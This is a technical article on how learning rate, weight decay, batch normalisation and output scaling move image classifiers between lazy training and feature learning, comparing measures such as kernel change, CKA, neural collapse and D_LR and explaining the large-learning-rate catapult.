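# How learning rate, weight decay and batch normalisation change feature learning in image classifiers, and whether this predicts test accuracy

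## Lazy training, feature learning and the settings that move a network between them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class the picture might belong to. Its hidden layers process the pixels in sequence, each computing a list of numbers (its activations) from the list before it. These activations are the network's features. The weights start as random numbers, and the features don't yet respond to anything in particular. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels. After training, some features may respond to edges, fur or wheels.

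A network can fit its training data in two ways. In feature learning, also called the rich regime, it reshapes its hidden features until the classes are easy to tell apart. In lazy training, it leaves the features almost unchanged and relies on many tiny weight changes that add up at the output. Real networks fall somewhere on a spectrum between the two. Researchers still argue over what should count as feature learning, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they all agree that, at a minimum, the hidden activations for a given input have to move away from their initial values. A network can meet this requirement without its new features being any better than the old ones.

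Three settings affect where a classifier falls between lazy training and feature learning: the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step; weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero; and batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network. Practitioners usually choose all three by trial and error to improve test accuracy (accuracy on images the network has not trained on). Their effects on features are easiest to work out by starting with lazy training, where the mathematics is unusually simple.

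### The linearised network and its kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x when its weights are θ, and θ₀ for the initial weights. One output is enough for now. If the weights stay close to θ₀, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ but still a complicated function of x, so the linearised network is far more flexible than a linear function of the pixels. It amounts to linear regression on fixed features, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), one for each weight. Every network follows its linearisation for the first few steps. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defines lazy training as the less expected case in which the network follows its linearisation until training stops.

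The central object is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

It measures how far a gradient step on example x′ moves the output on example x. Take the squared loss ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over training examples xᵢ with targets yᵢ, and let the steps be so small that time is effectively continuous. Three lines then connect the kernel to training:

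1. dθ/dt = −η Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)
2. df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)
3. If K never changes, f(x) ends at f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

Line 1 is gradient descent with learning rate η and line 2 is the chain rule, so both hold for any network. Line 3 requires a constant kernel, because only then is line 2 a linear differential equation with a simple solution. In line 3, K is the matrix of kernel values between training examples (assumed invertible), k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each training example, and f₀ is the network's initial outputs. During training, the errors on the training examples shrink by the factor e^(−ηKt), fastest along the eigenvectors of K with the largest eigenvalues. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives the solution at every time t.

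With f₀ = 0, line 3 is the standard formula for kernel regression, which predicts a new example's value from the training labels, weighted by how similar the examples are. A lazily trained network is therefore a kernel method. Its architecture and random initial weights fix the measure of similarity before training, and the data cannot change it afterwards.

The learning rate η appears in the derivation only multiplied by time. As long as the steps are tiny, a larger η therefore moves the network along the same training path faster, whether or not the kernel changes. If the learning rate changes which features a network learns, the cause must lie in what the continuous-time description leaves out, namely the finite size of the steps and the randomness of the batches.

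Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, under a particular scaling of the weights. Lee and colleagues proved a version for ordinary discrete steps, provided the learning rate stays below a threshold. To measure how quickly real networks approach the limit, they also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 2¹⁷ steps. The relative change in the first and last layers' weights fell as 1/√width, while the change in the kernel fell faster, roughly as 1/width.

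### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows both regimes has one input, fixed at 1, and two successive weights, u and v, so its output is uv. Both weights start at the same value s. The initial output is subtracted to give f = uv − s², so training begins at f = 0. The target is 1, and the kernel is the single number u² + v².

By symmetry the two weights stay equal, and training stops when both reach √(1 + s²). Everything depends on s:

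| Initial weight s | Final weight | Relative change in each weight | Kernel before | Kernel after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.5% | 200 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | about 900% | 0.02 | 2.02 |

Both networks fit the target perfectly. When the weights started large, a change of half a percent was enough, because each weight has a partner of size 10 that amplifies any change to it. The kernel hardly changed, and kernel regression would have predicted the whole course of training. When the weights started small, they had to grow tenfold and the kernel a hundredfold, so a linearisation at the starting point would have predicted that run very poorly.

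The relative sizes of the layers also affect whether training is lazy. Suppose u starts at 10 and v at 0. The output starts at zero, just as it would with two tiny weights, but v only has to reach about 0.1 and u barely changes. The kernel goes from 100 to 100.02, so this run is lazy too. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) exactly solved a slightly larger version of this model, with a vector in place of the first weight. They showed that a difference between the layers' squared sizes stays constant throughout training and affects the path training takes. In linear networks, they found rapid feature learning only from balanced starts. In networks with nonlinear activations, an imbalance that makes the early layers learn faster can speed up feature learning. Small initialisation therefore usually leads to rich training, though there are known exceptions.

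### Dividing the output by γ

Experimenters want a single dial for laziness, and the output scale provides one. Chizat and colleagues derived it by looking at one gradient step and comparing two relative changes, the drop in the loss and the change in ∇f. Training is lazy when the loss falls a lot while ∇f hardly moves. For the squared loss this is guaranteed if

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖² ≪ 1

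where ∇²f holds the second derivatives with respect to the weights, which is the curvature that linearisation throws away. Now divide the network's output by a number γ. Both ∇f and ∇²f shrink by the factor γ, but ∇f enters squared, so the ratio grows by γ. If the output starts at zero, the distance to the target is unaffected, and κ is simply proportional to γ. Small γ gives lazy training. (The condition is sufficient and no more than that, so a network with large κ may still turn out lazy.) For the two equal weights above, κ = 1/(2s²), which is 0.005 for the large start and 50 for the small one.

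Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, give a shorter argument for the same conclusion. To fit the labels, the output has to change by about 1. If the output is f/γ, then (1/γ) ∇f · Δθ must be about 1, and since ∇f at the start does not depend on γ, the weight change Δθ must be about as large as γ. A smaller γ therefore means the weights move less, which limits how much the features can change.

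The number γ is called the feature-learning strength, and two other familiar choices change it. One is the scale of the initial weights. In a network of q layers with ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying every initial weight by s multiplies the output by s^q, which in effect sets γ = s^(−q). For the two-weight network, s = 10 therefore gives γ = 0.01, and s = 0.1 gives γ = 100.

The other is width, which makes a network lazy only under some scalings of its output. A wide layer adds up the contributions of many neurons, so the designer has to scale the sum down. For a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, Chizat and colleagues showed that a prefactor of 1/√m drives κ to zero as m grows, so the network becomes lazy. The constant kernel of Jacot and colleagues belongs to this case. With a prefactor of 1/m, κ does not go to zero, and the network still learns features at any width.

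Many papers multiply the output by a number, written α or c, where others divide by γ. At a fixed width, γ = 1/α or 1/c, up to a constant. When the width N varies and the network already includes the usual 1/√N factor, the conversion is γ = 1/(α√N). *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) uses this convention. Experiments by Geiger and colleagues support the √N factor. They varied α over eleven orders of magnitude at several widths on a clothing-image dataset, and after rescaling, the test-error curves overlapped when plotted against α√N. The border between the regimes is therefore at the same γ whatever the width.

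Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues to show how γ affects individual neurons. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate a "teacher" network with three. At γ = 10, the neurons' weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. At γ ≈ 0.03, the weights hardly moved, though the loss still fell.

In every experiment of this kind, γ changes which learning rates work. Gradient descent near a minimum is stable only if η is below 2 divided by the curvature of the loss there, and that curvature depends on γ. Atanasov and colleagues calculate this limit for a chain of L layers that share a single weight w, starting at 1, with output (w^L − 1)/γ and target 1. The solution is w = (γ + 1)^(1/L). For L = 2, this reproduces the relative weight changes in the table, and the largest stable learning rate is about 0.00005 for γ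 = 0.01 and about 50, a million times larger, for γ = 100. In general, the limit grows as γ² when γ is small and as γ^(2/L) when γ is large. An experimenter who changes γ but keeps η fixed may be comparing a network that trains well with one that diverges or makes almost no progress. Chizat and colleagues avoid part of the problem by dividing the loss by α².

### What the three settings do to an update

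Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. With weight decay of strength λ, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

where L is the loss on the current batch. As *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) spells out, this is the same as plain SGD on the loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The learning rate η appears in both terms. It scales the gradient step and, together with λ, sets how much the weights shrink. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.99995 at each step. At this rate, a weight that received no gradient would fall to 37% of its starting value after 20,000 steps, or roughly 50 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes) in batches of 128. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards θ₀, which fits poorly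 with the assumption behind linearisation that weights stay near where they began.

Papers define λ differently. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) writes the shrinking factor as 1 − λ, so its λ is the product ηλ in the formula above. The paper also shows that the effect of weight decay depends on the optimiser. Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the decay term is added to the gradient before this division (coupled decay), weights with large gradients decay less than others. The variant AdamW applies the decay to the weights separately (decoupled decay), so all weights shrink at the same rate. For plain SGD, the two methods are equivalent apart from the rescaling by η.

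Batch normalisation alters the network itself, and changes the gradient that way. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015), where it let them match the best ImageNet classifier of the time with 7% of the training steps. For each unit in a layer, the network takes the unit's values across the current batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. (The learned scale often goes by the letter γ as well, and has nothing to do with feature-learning strength.)

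If a unit's values on three images are 1, 2 and 3, batch normalisation turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling all the weights that feed the unit changes the values to 2, 4 and 6, which normalise to the same three numbers. The output no longer depends on the scale of those weights, so the simple account from the two-weight network, where the size of the weights decided everything, no longer holds. Weight decay therefore cannot change the network's function merely by shrinking weights that feed a normalised layer. It can still act through the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the squared norm of those weights and sets how fast their direction changes.

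Whether training is offline or online can also reverse conclusions about the effect of γ. Offline training, the normal method for CIFAR-10, passes repeatedly over a fixed training set, while online training uses new data in every batch. Atanasov and colleagues train online, using versions of the standard image sets enlarged to a million or more images, because repeating data leads to overfitting, which makes it hard to isolate γ's effect on optimisation. In their runs, networks with large γ matched or beat those with γ = 1 if they trained for long enough, while Geiger and colleagues, training offline, found that performance got worse at large γ.

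### Two questions

We therefore ask whether the learning rate, weight decay and batch normalisation change how much feature learning takes place in an image classifier, and whether the amount of feature learning predicts test accuracy.

Feature learning and test accuracy need to be assessed separately, even though the settings that give good accuracy often seem to give rich features as well. The evidence comes from theory, controlled experiments and correlations across trained networks, which may not agree. The theorems are mostly about how far the kernel moves in simplified networks (very wide, or linear, or trained with tiny steps). They can leave accuracy open, since a fixed kernel that suits the task may do better than learned features that don't. In experiments on real images by Geiger and colleagues, fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional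 networks, which are designed for images, did better on CIFAR-10 with feature learning.

Controlled experiments use real classifiers, but it is hard to change one thing at a time. Raising the learning rate also changes the noise, the stability and how far training gets in the time allowed. Even setting laziness directly has this problem. Chizat and colleagues trained a wide version of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and got 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. The training accuracies were 99.9% and 61.0%, so the lazy network never fitted its training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned linear problem. Some of the 28-point gap in test accuracy is therefore a failure of optimisation, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

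Two quantities may be correlated because a third factor drives both. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, measured feature learning without reference to accuracy. In their comparisons, the best learning rate, the strongest weight decay they report and the presence of batch normalisation each coincided with richer features and higher test accuracy. Yet a ResNet-18, another standard convolutional network, scored almost as rich when they trained it on CIFAR-10 with completely shuffled labels, which left nothing to learn that could apply to new images.

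## Measuring how much feature learning took place

There are two ways to measure feature learning. Researchers can compare the trained network with its initial state to see how much has changed, or they can check the trained network alone for properties that feature learning usually produces. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network, so the results of later experiments depend partly on which measure the experimenters chose.

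### Change in the tangent kernel

The most direct measure comes straight from the definition of lazy training. Take a set of images, and let K₀ be the matrix of tangent-kernel values between them before training and K the same matrix afterwards. The relative change is

‖K − K₀‖ / ‖K₀‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the two-weight network above, it is 0.01 from the large start and 100 from the small one. Geiger and colleagues found that in the feature-learning regime the kernel change grows as a power of γ. The exponent is below 2 and approaches 2 as networks get deeper.

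Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, use a version that ignores scale:

S = 1 − Tr(K K₀ᵀ) / (‖K‖ ‖K₀‖)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is written as one long list of numbers. Multiplying the whole kernel by 100 leaves S at zero, so S is zero from both starts on the two-weight network, whose kernel is a single number. Ignoring scale makes sense because k(x)ᵀK⁻¹ in the kernel regression formula stays the same when every kernel value grows by the same factor. Uniform growth makes training faster without changing which examples the network treats as similar.

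Fort and colleagues also track the kernel's velocity, which is the distance S between kernels measured 0.4 epochs apart, divided by that time (an epoch is one pass through the training set). In a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 or its 100-class sibling CIFAR-100, the kernel changed quickly for two or three epochs and then slowly and steadily, even when the learning rate stayed constant. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) still uses both quantities and treats a high velocity as characteristic of the rich regime. A low velocity late in training is weak evidence of how much feature learning took place overall, because most of it may have happened in the first few epochs.

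To find out whether the early movement was useful, Fort and colleagues trained networks normally up to some epoch, linearised them at that point, and continued training with the kernel frozen. A kernel frozen after three or four epochs had at most a third of the initial kernel's error. One frozen after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs matched the fully trained network.

The tangent kernel takes a lot of computation because every entry requires gradients with respect to all the weights. For 1,000 images and ten classes, that means 10,000 gradients, each with about 11 million components in a ResNet-18. Nam and colleagues consider this infeasible even for moderately sized vision models and leave the tangent kernel out of their comparisons.

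Kernel movement can overstate feature learning because it includes changes from any cause, such as weight decay acting on a network that is learning nothing. It can also miss feature learning, since *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that hidden layers can evolve even in the lazy regime, where the kernel barely moves. As a layer gets wider, the change in each neuron's activation shrinks towards zero, but these changes add up across the layer. If N activations each move by 1/√N, the vector of activations moves a distance of 1.

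### Three cheaper measures

Most researchers who want a cheaper measure look at the last-layer features, the list Φ(x) of p activations that the final layer receives for image x. The inner products Φ(x)·Φ(x′) form a kernel of their own, and computing it takes only forward passes. To compare two such kernels A and B, the usual tool is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(A, B) = Tr(c(A) c(B)) / (‖c(A)‖ ‖c(B)‖)

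CKA is the same cosine as before, except that the operation c first removes the part of the features that all images share. ReLU activations are never negative, so this shared part is often large and would otherwise make almost any two kernels look alike. CKA runs from 0 to 1. The similarity to the initial features, S_init, is the CKA between the feature kernels before and after training, and a low value counts as rich feature learning. Like the tangent-kernel measures, S_init can show that the features changed but not how they changed.

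The squared parameter norm, ‖θ‖², requires almost no computation. Some researchers take a small norm as a sign of feature learning, because small initial weights usually lead to feature learning. Nam and colleagues object that this gets the causation backwards, since weights can also shrink for reasons unrelated to feature learning.

The last of the three comes from neural collapse, a state that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly, and it has four parts:

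1. The features of all training images in a class shrink to a single point, the class mean (NC1).
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart (NC2).
3. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean (NC3).
4. The network's decision reduces to picking the class with the nearest mean (NC4).

The first part gives a number, also called NC1:

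NC1 = Tr(Σ_b† Σ_W)

Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, and Σ_b is the covariance of the class means. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_b only in directions where the class means differ. NC1 measures the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, and it falls to zero under neural collapse. Computing it requires class labels, and it has no upper limit. The pseudo-inverse is also numerically unstable when the class means barely differ in some directions.

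### D_LR step by step

Theory suggests that simple linear networks in the rich regime learn only as many features as their outputs need. The low-rank richness measure D_LR of Nam and colleagues tests whether this is true of a trained network's last-layer features. Computing it takes four steps.

1. **Describe the features.** The feature operator T turns a function f on images into another function, T[f](x′), which is the average of Φ(x)·Φ(x′) f(x) over images x. Its eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … are the independent patterns present in the features, and its eigenvalues ρ₁, ρ₂, … are their strengths.
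2. **Describe the ideal.** The network's C outputs are C functions on images. Let P be the projection that keeps the part of any function that is a combination of these outputs and discards the rest. If the features contained only what the outputs use, all at equal strength, T would be a multiple of P, apart from a constant function that CKA removes.
3. **Compare the two** by computing CKA(T, P).
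4. **Subtract from one**, so that D_LR = 1 − CKA(T, P). Zero is the richest possible value.

For a small example, take two uncorrelated output functions with mean zero, and suppose they are combinations of the first two eigenfunctions. Then Tr(TP) = ρ₁ + ρ₂ and ‖P‖ = √2, so

CKA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂) / (√2 · √(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + ρ₃² + …))

| Feature eigenvalues | CKA | D_LR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 equal to 1, the rest 0 | 2/(√2·√2) = 1 | 0 |
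| 10 equal to 1 | 2/(√2·√10) = 0.447 | 0.553 |
| 2 equal to 1, 8 equal to 0.1 | 2/(√2·√2.08) = 0.981 | 0.019 |
| 1 and 0.1, the rest 0 | 1.1/(√2·√1.01) = 0.774 | 0.226 |

With ten equal features, the last layer has to select the two relevant ones and ignore the other eight, as expected when the earlier layers have not adapted to the task. Eight weak extra features have little effect on the score. The last row shows a drawback of the measure, since the network has no superfluous features but still scores well above zero because its two features differ in strength.

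If m equally strong features serve C outputs, then D_LR = 1 − √(C/m). A D_LR of 0.05 then corresponds to about 10% more features than outputs, and a D_LR of 0.56 to about five times as many features as outputs.

In practice, Nam and colleagues pass n images through the network, record the features and outputs, and compute the CKA between their two n × n matrices of inner products. This replaces the exact projection P with the raw outputs, and the two agree when the outputs are uncorrelated and equally large. Somewhat more than p images is enough, and the calculation takes less than a minute on a laptop.

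D_LR includes neural collapse as a special case. If D_LR is zero on a balanced training set that the network fits perfectly, then Φ(x)·Φ(x′) takes one value for every pair of images in the same class, including an image paired with itself, and another for every pair from different classes. The squared distance between the features of two images in the same class is then zero, which is NC1, and the symmetry between classes gives NC2. But D_LR doesn't use labels, so it also works on test images, on networks that make mistakes, and outside classification. For example, when Nam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to predict handwritten digits as a single number, the trained network used two features, one of them constant.

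### Testing the measures

Nam and colleagues ran two tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the right answer seemed clear beforehand. In the first, they trained a fully connected network for 200 epochs with a learning rate of one millionth and strong weight decay, so that training did little except shrink the weights. Test accuracy went from 9.85% to 10.0%, which is chance level. In the second, they divided the targets y by α = 0.2, 2 or 20. Fitting the network's output f to y/α is the same as fitting αf to y, so these networks have γ = 5, 0.5 and 0.05, and the last should be the laziest. All three fitted their training data perfectly.

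| Measure (lower = richer) | Decay only: start | Decay only: end | Targets ÷ 0.2 | Targets ÷ 2 | Targets ÷ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_LR | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| S_init | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| ‖θ‖² | 3,100 | 0.000022 | 3,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| NC1 | 120,000 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 23,000 | 3,200 | 810 |

In the decay test, all three older measures fell, which would normally indicate feature learning, while D_LR rose to its maximum. In the second test, only D_LR ranked the networks in the expected order, and NC1 ranked them in exactly the reverse order.

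These results favour D_LR, but the comparison is a little unfair to NC1. Nam and colleagues added 10⁻⁴ to the diagonal of Σ_b to keep the pseudo-inverse stable, which makes NC1 sensitive to the overall size of the features, unlike the exact formula. In every column, the reported NC1 is close to 10,000 times the total within-class variance, as expected if the added constant dominated. When it dominates, features that shrink for any reason look collapsed. The decay test is also extreme. The network's outputs barely vary between images, which leaves very little for D_LR to compare, so the test shows that D_LR avoids one false positive but gives little evidence of how well it measures feature learning in ordinary networks.

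S_init is about 0.05 even when the targets are divided by 20, so the last-layer features of that network bear almost no resemblance to the initial ones. Nam and colleagues count this as a failure of S_init. But if lazy training means that the features stay nearly fixed, the network wasn't lazy and the low S_init was correct. On this reading, the features of all three networks changed a lot during training, and D_LR ranked the networks by how economical their final features were, which did follow γ.

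A cleaner check is to freeze every layer except the last, so that the features cannot change. A convolutional network trained this way on MNIST had a D_LR of 0.51, compared with 0.043 when all its layers were trained. The untrained network in the decay test scored 0.59. Networks with unchanged random features therefore seem to score around 0.5 or 0.6, which makes that range a better reference point than 1, since lazy networks do not usually reach 1.

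The remaining test uses grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. Nam and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. At step 200 it had 100% training accuracy, 5.2% test accuracy and a D_LR of 0.51. By step 3,000, test accuracy was 99.8% and D_LR had fallen to 0.11. This fall validates the measure if grokking is a switch from lazy to rich training, which is a popular explanation.

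In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) dispute the strict form of that explanation. They trained fully connected networks and transformers on modular addition, composing permutations and a parity task. Throughout training they measured the critical dimension, roughly the fewest dimensions into which the features can be randomly projected while a linear classifier can still separate the classes. Between 20% and 80% of its total fall on training data, and 5–50% on test data, came before test accuracy began to rise sharply. The critical dimension should have stayed flat until then if the features were fixed until grokking began. They conclude that the features improve gradually from early on, while the last layer adapts faster and fits the training examples.

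They also re-examined a known case of grokking on MNIST, produced by making the initial weights more than four times larger and training on only 1,000 images. The features got worse before test accuracy rose. A new linear classifier trained on them became less accurate, and the critical dimension went up. With normal initial weights and the full training set, the delay in test accuracy disappeared. So grokking is a less reliable reference point for the test than assumed. The fall in D_LR from 0.51 to 0.11 is real, but two readings can't show whether it was sudden, and the network may already have been learning features at step 200.

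### Limits of D_LR

D_LR uses only the last layer. Nam and colleagues tried earlier layers and found that they added little. They note that the comparison makes less sense there because nonlinear layers still lie between those features and the output. When they trained a network one layer at a time, giving each layer a temporary classifier, the features collapsed as early as the second layer and the finished network performed worse. Collapse may therefore be strongest in whichever layer feeds a classifier directly, in which case D_LR could leave out much of the feature learning in earlier layers.

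The measure also assumes balanced classes or, more exactly, target functions that are uncorrelated and equally large. When some targets are larger than others, the network can produce the difference through stronger features or through larger weights in the last layer. Two networks that compute the same function could then get different values of D_LR. Weight decay affects how much of the difference comes from the features and how much from the last layer, so comparing decay strengths on unbalanced data would be especially risky.

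The deepest assumption is that low-rank features at the end of training are a sign of rich training. Low rank is easy to find in standard image classifiers. Nam and colleagues count significant features with an effective dimension, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues, which equals d when d eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. After training on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 with 512 last-layer features had an effective dimension of 99.9, almost exactly the number of classes. The cause of the low rank is harder to establish. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) reports that a training method designed to find flat regions of the loss also lowers feature rank, on datasets from CIFAR-10 up to ImageNet. Rank there is the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance. A difference in rank between two networks may therefore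 reflect how flat a solution each training method finds, rather than how far each network moved from its linearisation.

D_LR ignores the starting point, so it can overestimate or underestimate how much the features changed. If someone took a fully collapsed network, froze its features and retrained only the last layer on the same task, D_LR would be near zero although no feature had changed. Conversely, a four-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 finished with a D_LR of 0.48, about the same as a network with frozen features, while a ResNet-18 reached 0.026. Yet the fully connected network's features had clearly changed. They concentrated on ten patterns early in training, and the network began to use more from around epoch 30. Reporting S_init alongside D_LR would catch both kinds of error with little extra work.

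### More than one kind of feature learning

All the measures so far place networks on a single line from lazy to rich. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue that this loses information. They treat the features of each class as a cloud of points and measure its shape. Their main quantity, manifold capacity, is roughly the number of classes divided by the smallest number of dimensions in which the clouds can still be separated after a random projection. It is approximately

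capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

where R is the radius of a typical cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is the number of directions in which it effectively spreads. Clouds with R = 1 and D = 10 have a capacity of 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, and halving the dimension instead raises it to 0.4, so networks can reach a similar capacity in different ways.

When Chou and colleagues increased γ in two-layer networks trained on artificial data, the clouds' radius and dimension both shrank at first. At still larger γ, the dimension kept falling but the radius grew again. The clouds' shape can also change during training in ways that accuracy doesn't reflect. In a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off quickly, but the clouds went through at least four stages, first contracting, then becoming more aligned with one another, then moving apart, and finally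 settling.

In recurrent networks trained on neuroscience tasks, some initial weights led to much larger increases in capacity than others, which would normally count as richer learning. But all the networks finished with about the same capacity, and those that appeared to learn more had started with worse features. Detecting this requires measuring capacity both before and after training.

The clearest example for image classifiers comes from reusing features on a new task. Chou and colleagues trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at different values of γ, then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise the CIFAR-100 classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose as γ approached about 0.1, then dropped sharply around γ = 1, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 showed no such drop. The CIFAR-100 clouds had grown in radius in the VGG-11 and in dimension in the ResNet-18.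 A lazy-to-rich scale would rank both networks as very rich, but would not show that their features had become less useful for the new task, or that the clouds had changed differently in each network.

One drawback of using capacity to test whether feature learning predicts accuracy is that capacity depends on the class labels and measures how easily the classes can be separated, which is close to what accuracy measures. Chou and colleagues prove that test accuracy is an increasing function of capacity for a two-layer network after one gradient step. A correlation between the two therefore follows partly from how capacity is defined. D_LR is a cruder measure, but its formula contains neither labels nor accuracy, so a correlation between D_LR and test accuracy is an empirical result about networks.

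## Theory: how the learning rate decides whether the kernel stays fixed

When gradient steps are not tiny, the learning rate can change the path a network takes during training as well as its speed. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) shows how this happens in a network simple enough to have exact formulas for its output and kernel at every step. Above a certain learning rate, this network can train only if its kernel changes.

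### The catapult

The network is a wide version of the two-weight network above, with n hidden neurons and no nonlinear activation. It trains on a single example with input 1 and target 0. Its output is

f = u·v / √n

where the vector u holds the weights into the hidden neurons and v the weights out of them, all starting as standard normal random numbers. The loss is f²/2. The kernel is the single number K = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which starts near 2. One gradient step changes the weights to

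u − av and v − au, with a = ηf/√n

Multiplying these out gives a new value for u·v, and therefore for f, and a new value for ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², and therefore for K:

f becomes f (1 − ηK + η²f²/n)

K becomes K + (ηf²/n)(ηK − 4)

Both formulas are exact. In a wide network f²/n starts out tiny, so K hardly moves at first and each step multiplies f by roughly 1 − ηK. What happens next depends on the learning rate:

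- Below 2/K, the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The output shrinks to zero before K has changed much, so training is lazy.
- Between 2/K and 4/K, the output flips sign at every step and grows until f²/n is no longer small. Since ηK − 4 is negative, K then falls. Once K is below 2/η, the output shrinks and training converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult.
- Above 4/K, ηK − 4 is positive, so the growing output raises K, which makes the output grow even faster. Training diverges.

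Here are five steps with n = 100, starting from f = 1 and K = 2, so that the boundaries are at η = 1 and η = 2:

| Step | f (η = 0.8) | K (η = 0.8) | f (η = 1.5) | K (η = 1.5) | f (η = 2.2) | K (η = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −0.59 | 1.98 | −1.98 | 1.99 | −3.35 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.97 | 3.74 | 1.93 | 9.64 | 2.11 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 1.97 | −5.88 | 1.69 | 8.18 | 3.44 |
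| 4 | 0.12 | 1.97 | 4.47 | 0.93 | −27.2 | 8.67 |
| 5 | −0.07 | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.16 | −478 | 253 |

At η = 1.5, the loss climbs from 0.5 to 17 in three steps, then falls to 0.02 in the next two. K ends up at about 0.15, far below 2/η = 1.33. The output starts to shrink at step 4, slightly before K falls below 2/η, because the term η²f²/n offsets part of ηK. This offset vanishes as f shrinks, so the loss can go to zero only if K falls below 2/η.

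The catapult also meets the minimum requirement for feature learning. The hidden activations on this input are the entries of u, and each step changes them by a times the entries of v. At η = 0.8, a is never larger than 0.08. At η = 1.5 it reaches 0.88, so the activations change by nearly their own size. Extra width delays this but does not prevent it. The output has to grow to about √n before K changes substantially, and if it doubles at every step, that takes about three steps for 100 neurons and ten for a million. This is consistent with the constant-kernel theorem of Lee and colleagues, which only covers learning rates below the threshold.

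It is less clear whether the new features are any better. While the output is growing, it is much larger than the target, so the labels have almost no influence on how the kernel changes. With several training examples, the errors grow fastest along the kernel's top eigenvector, and the catapult lowers the top eigenvalue whether or not that direction matters for the task. Lewkowycz and colleagues point out that the catapult shrinks the parts of u and v that are at right angles to each other, and speculate that this helps generalisation. After this short burst of feature learning, the kernel settles again and lazy training follows from a new starting point. In a network with one hidden layer, trained on 512 handwritten digits, a linearisation taken at step 10 matched the accuracy of the full network for learning rates up to about 4/K.

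Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the predicted boundaries on real networks with squared loss, where K is the top eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by the number of examples. For a Wide ResNet (a residual network with extra channels) on CIFAR-10, the lower boundary was η = 0.18. The top eigenvalue stayed constant at learning rates below this. At higher rates, the loss spiked for fewer than ten steps and the eigenvalue ended up below 2/η. The predicted upper boundary was too low for networks with ReLU activations, which trained at rates up to about 12/K. Lewkowycz and colleagues suspect that ReLU adds a separate mechanism for reducing curvature.

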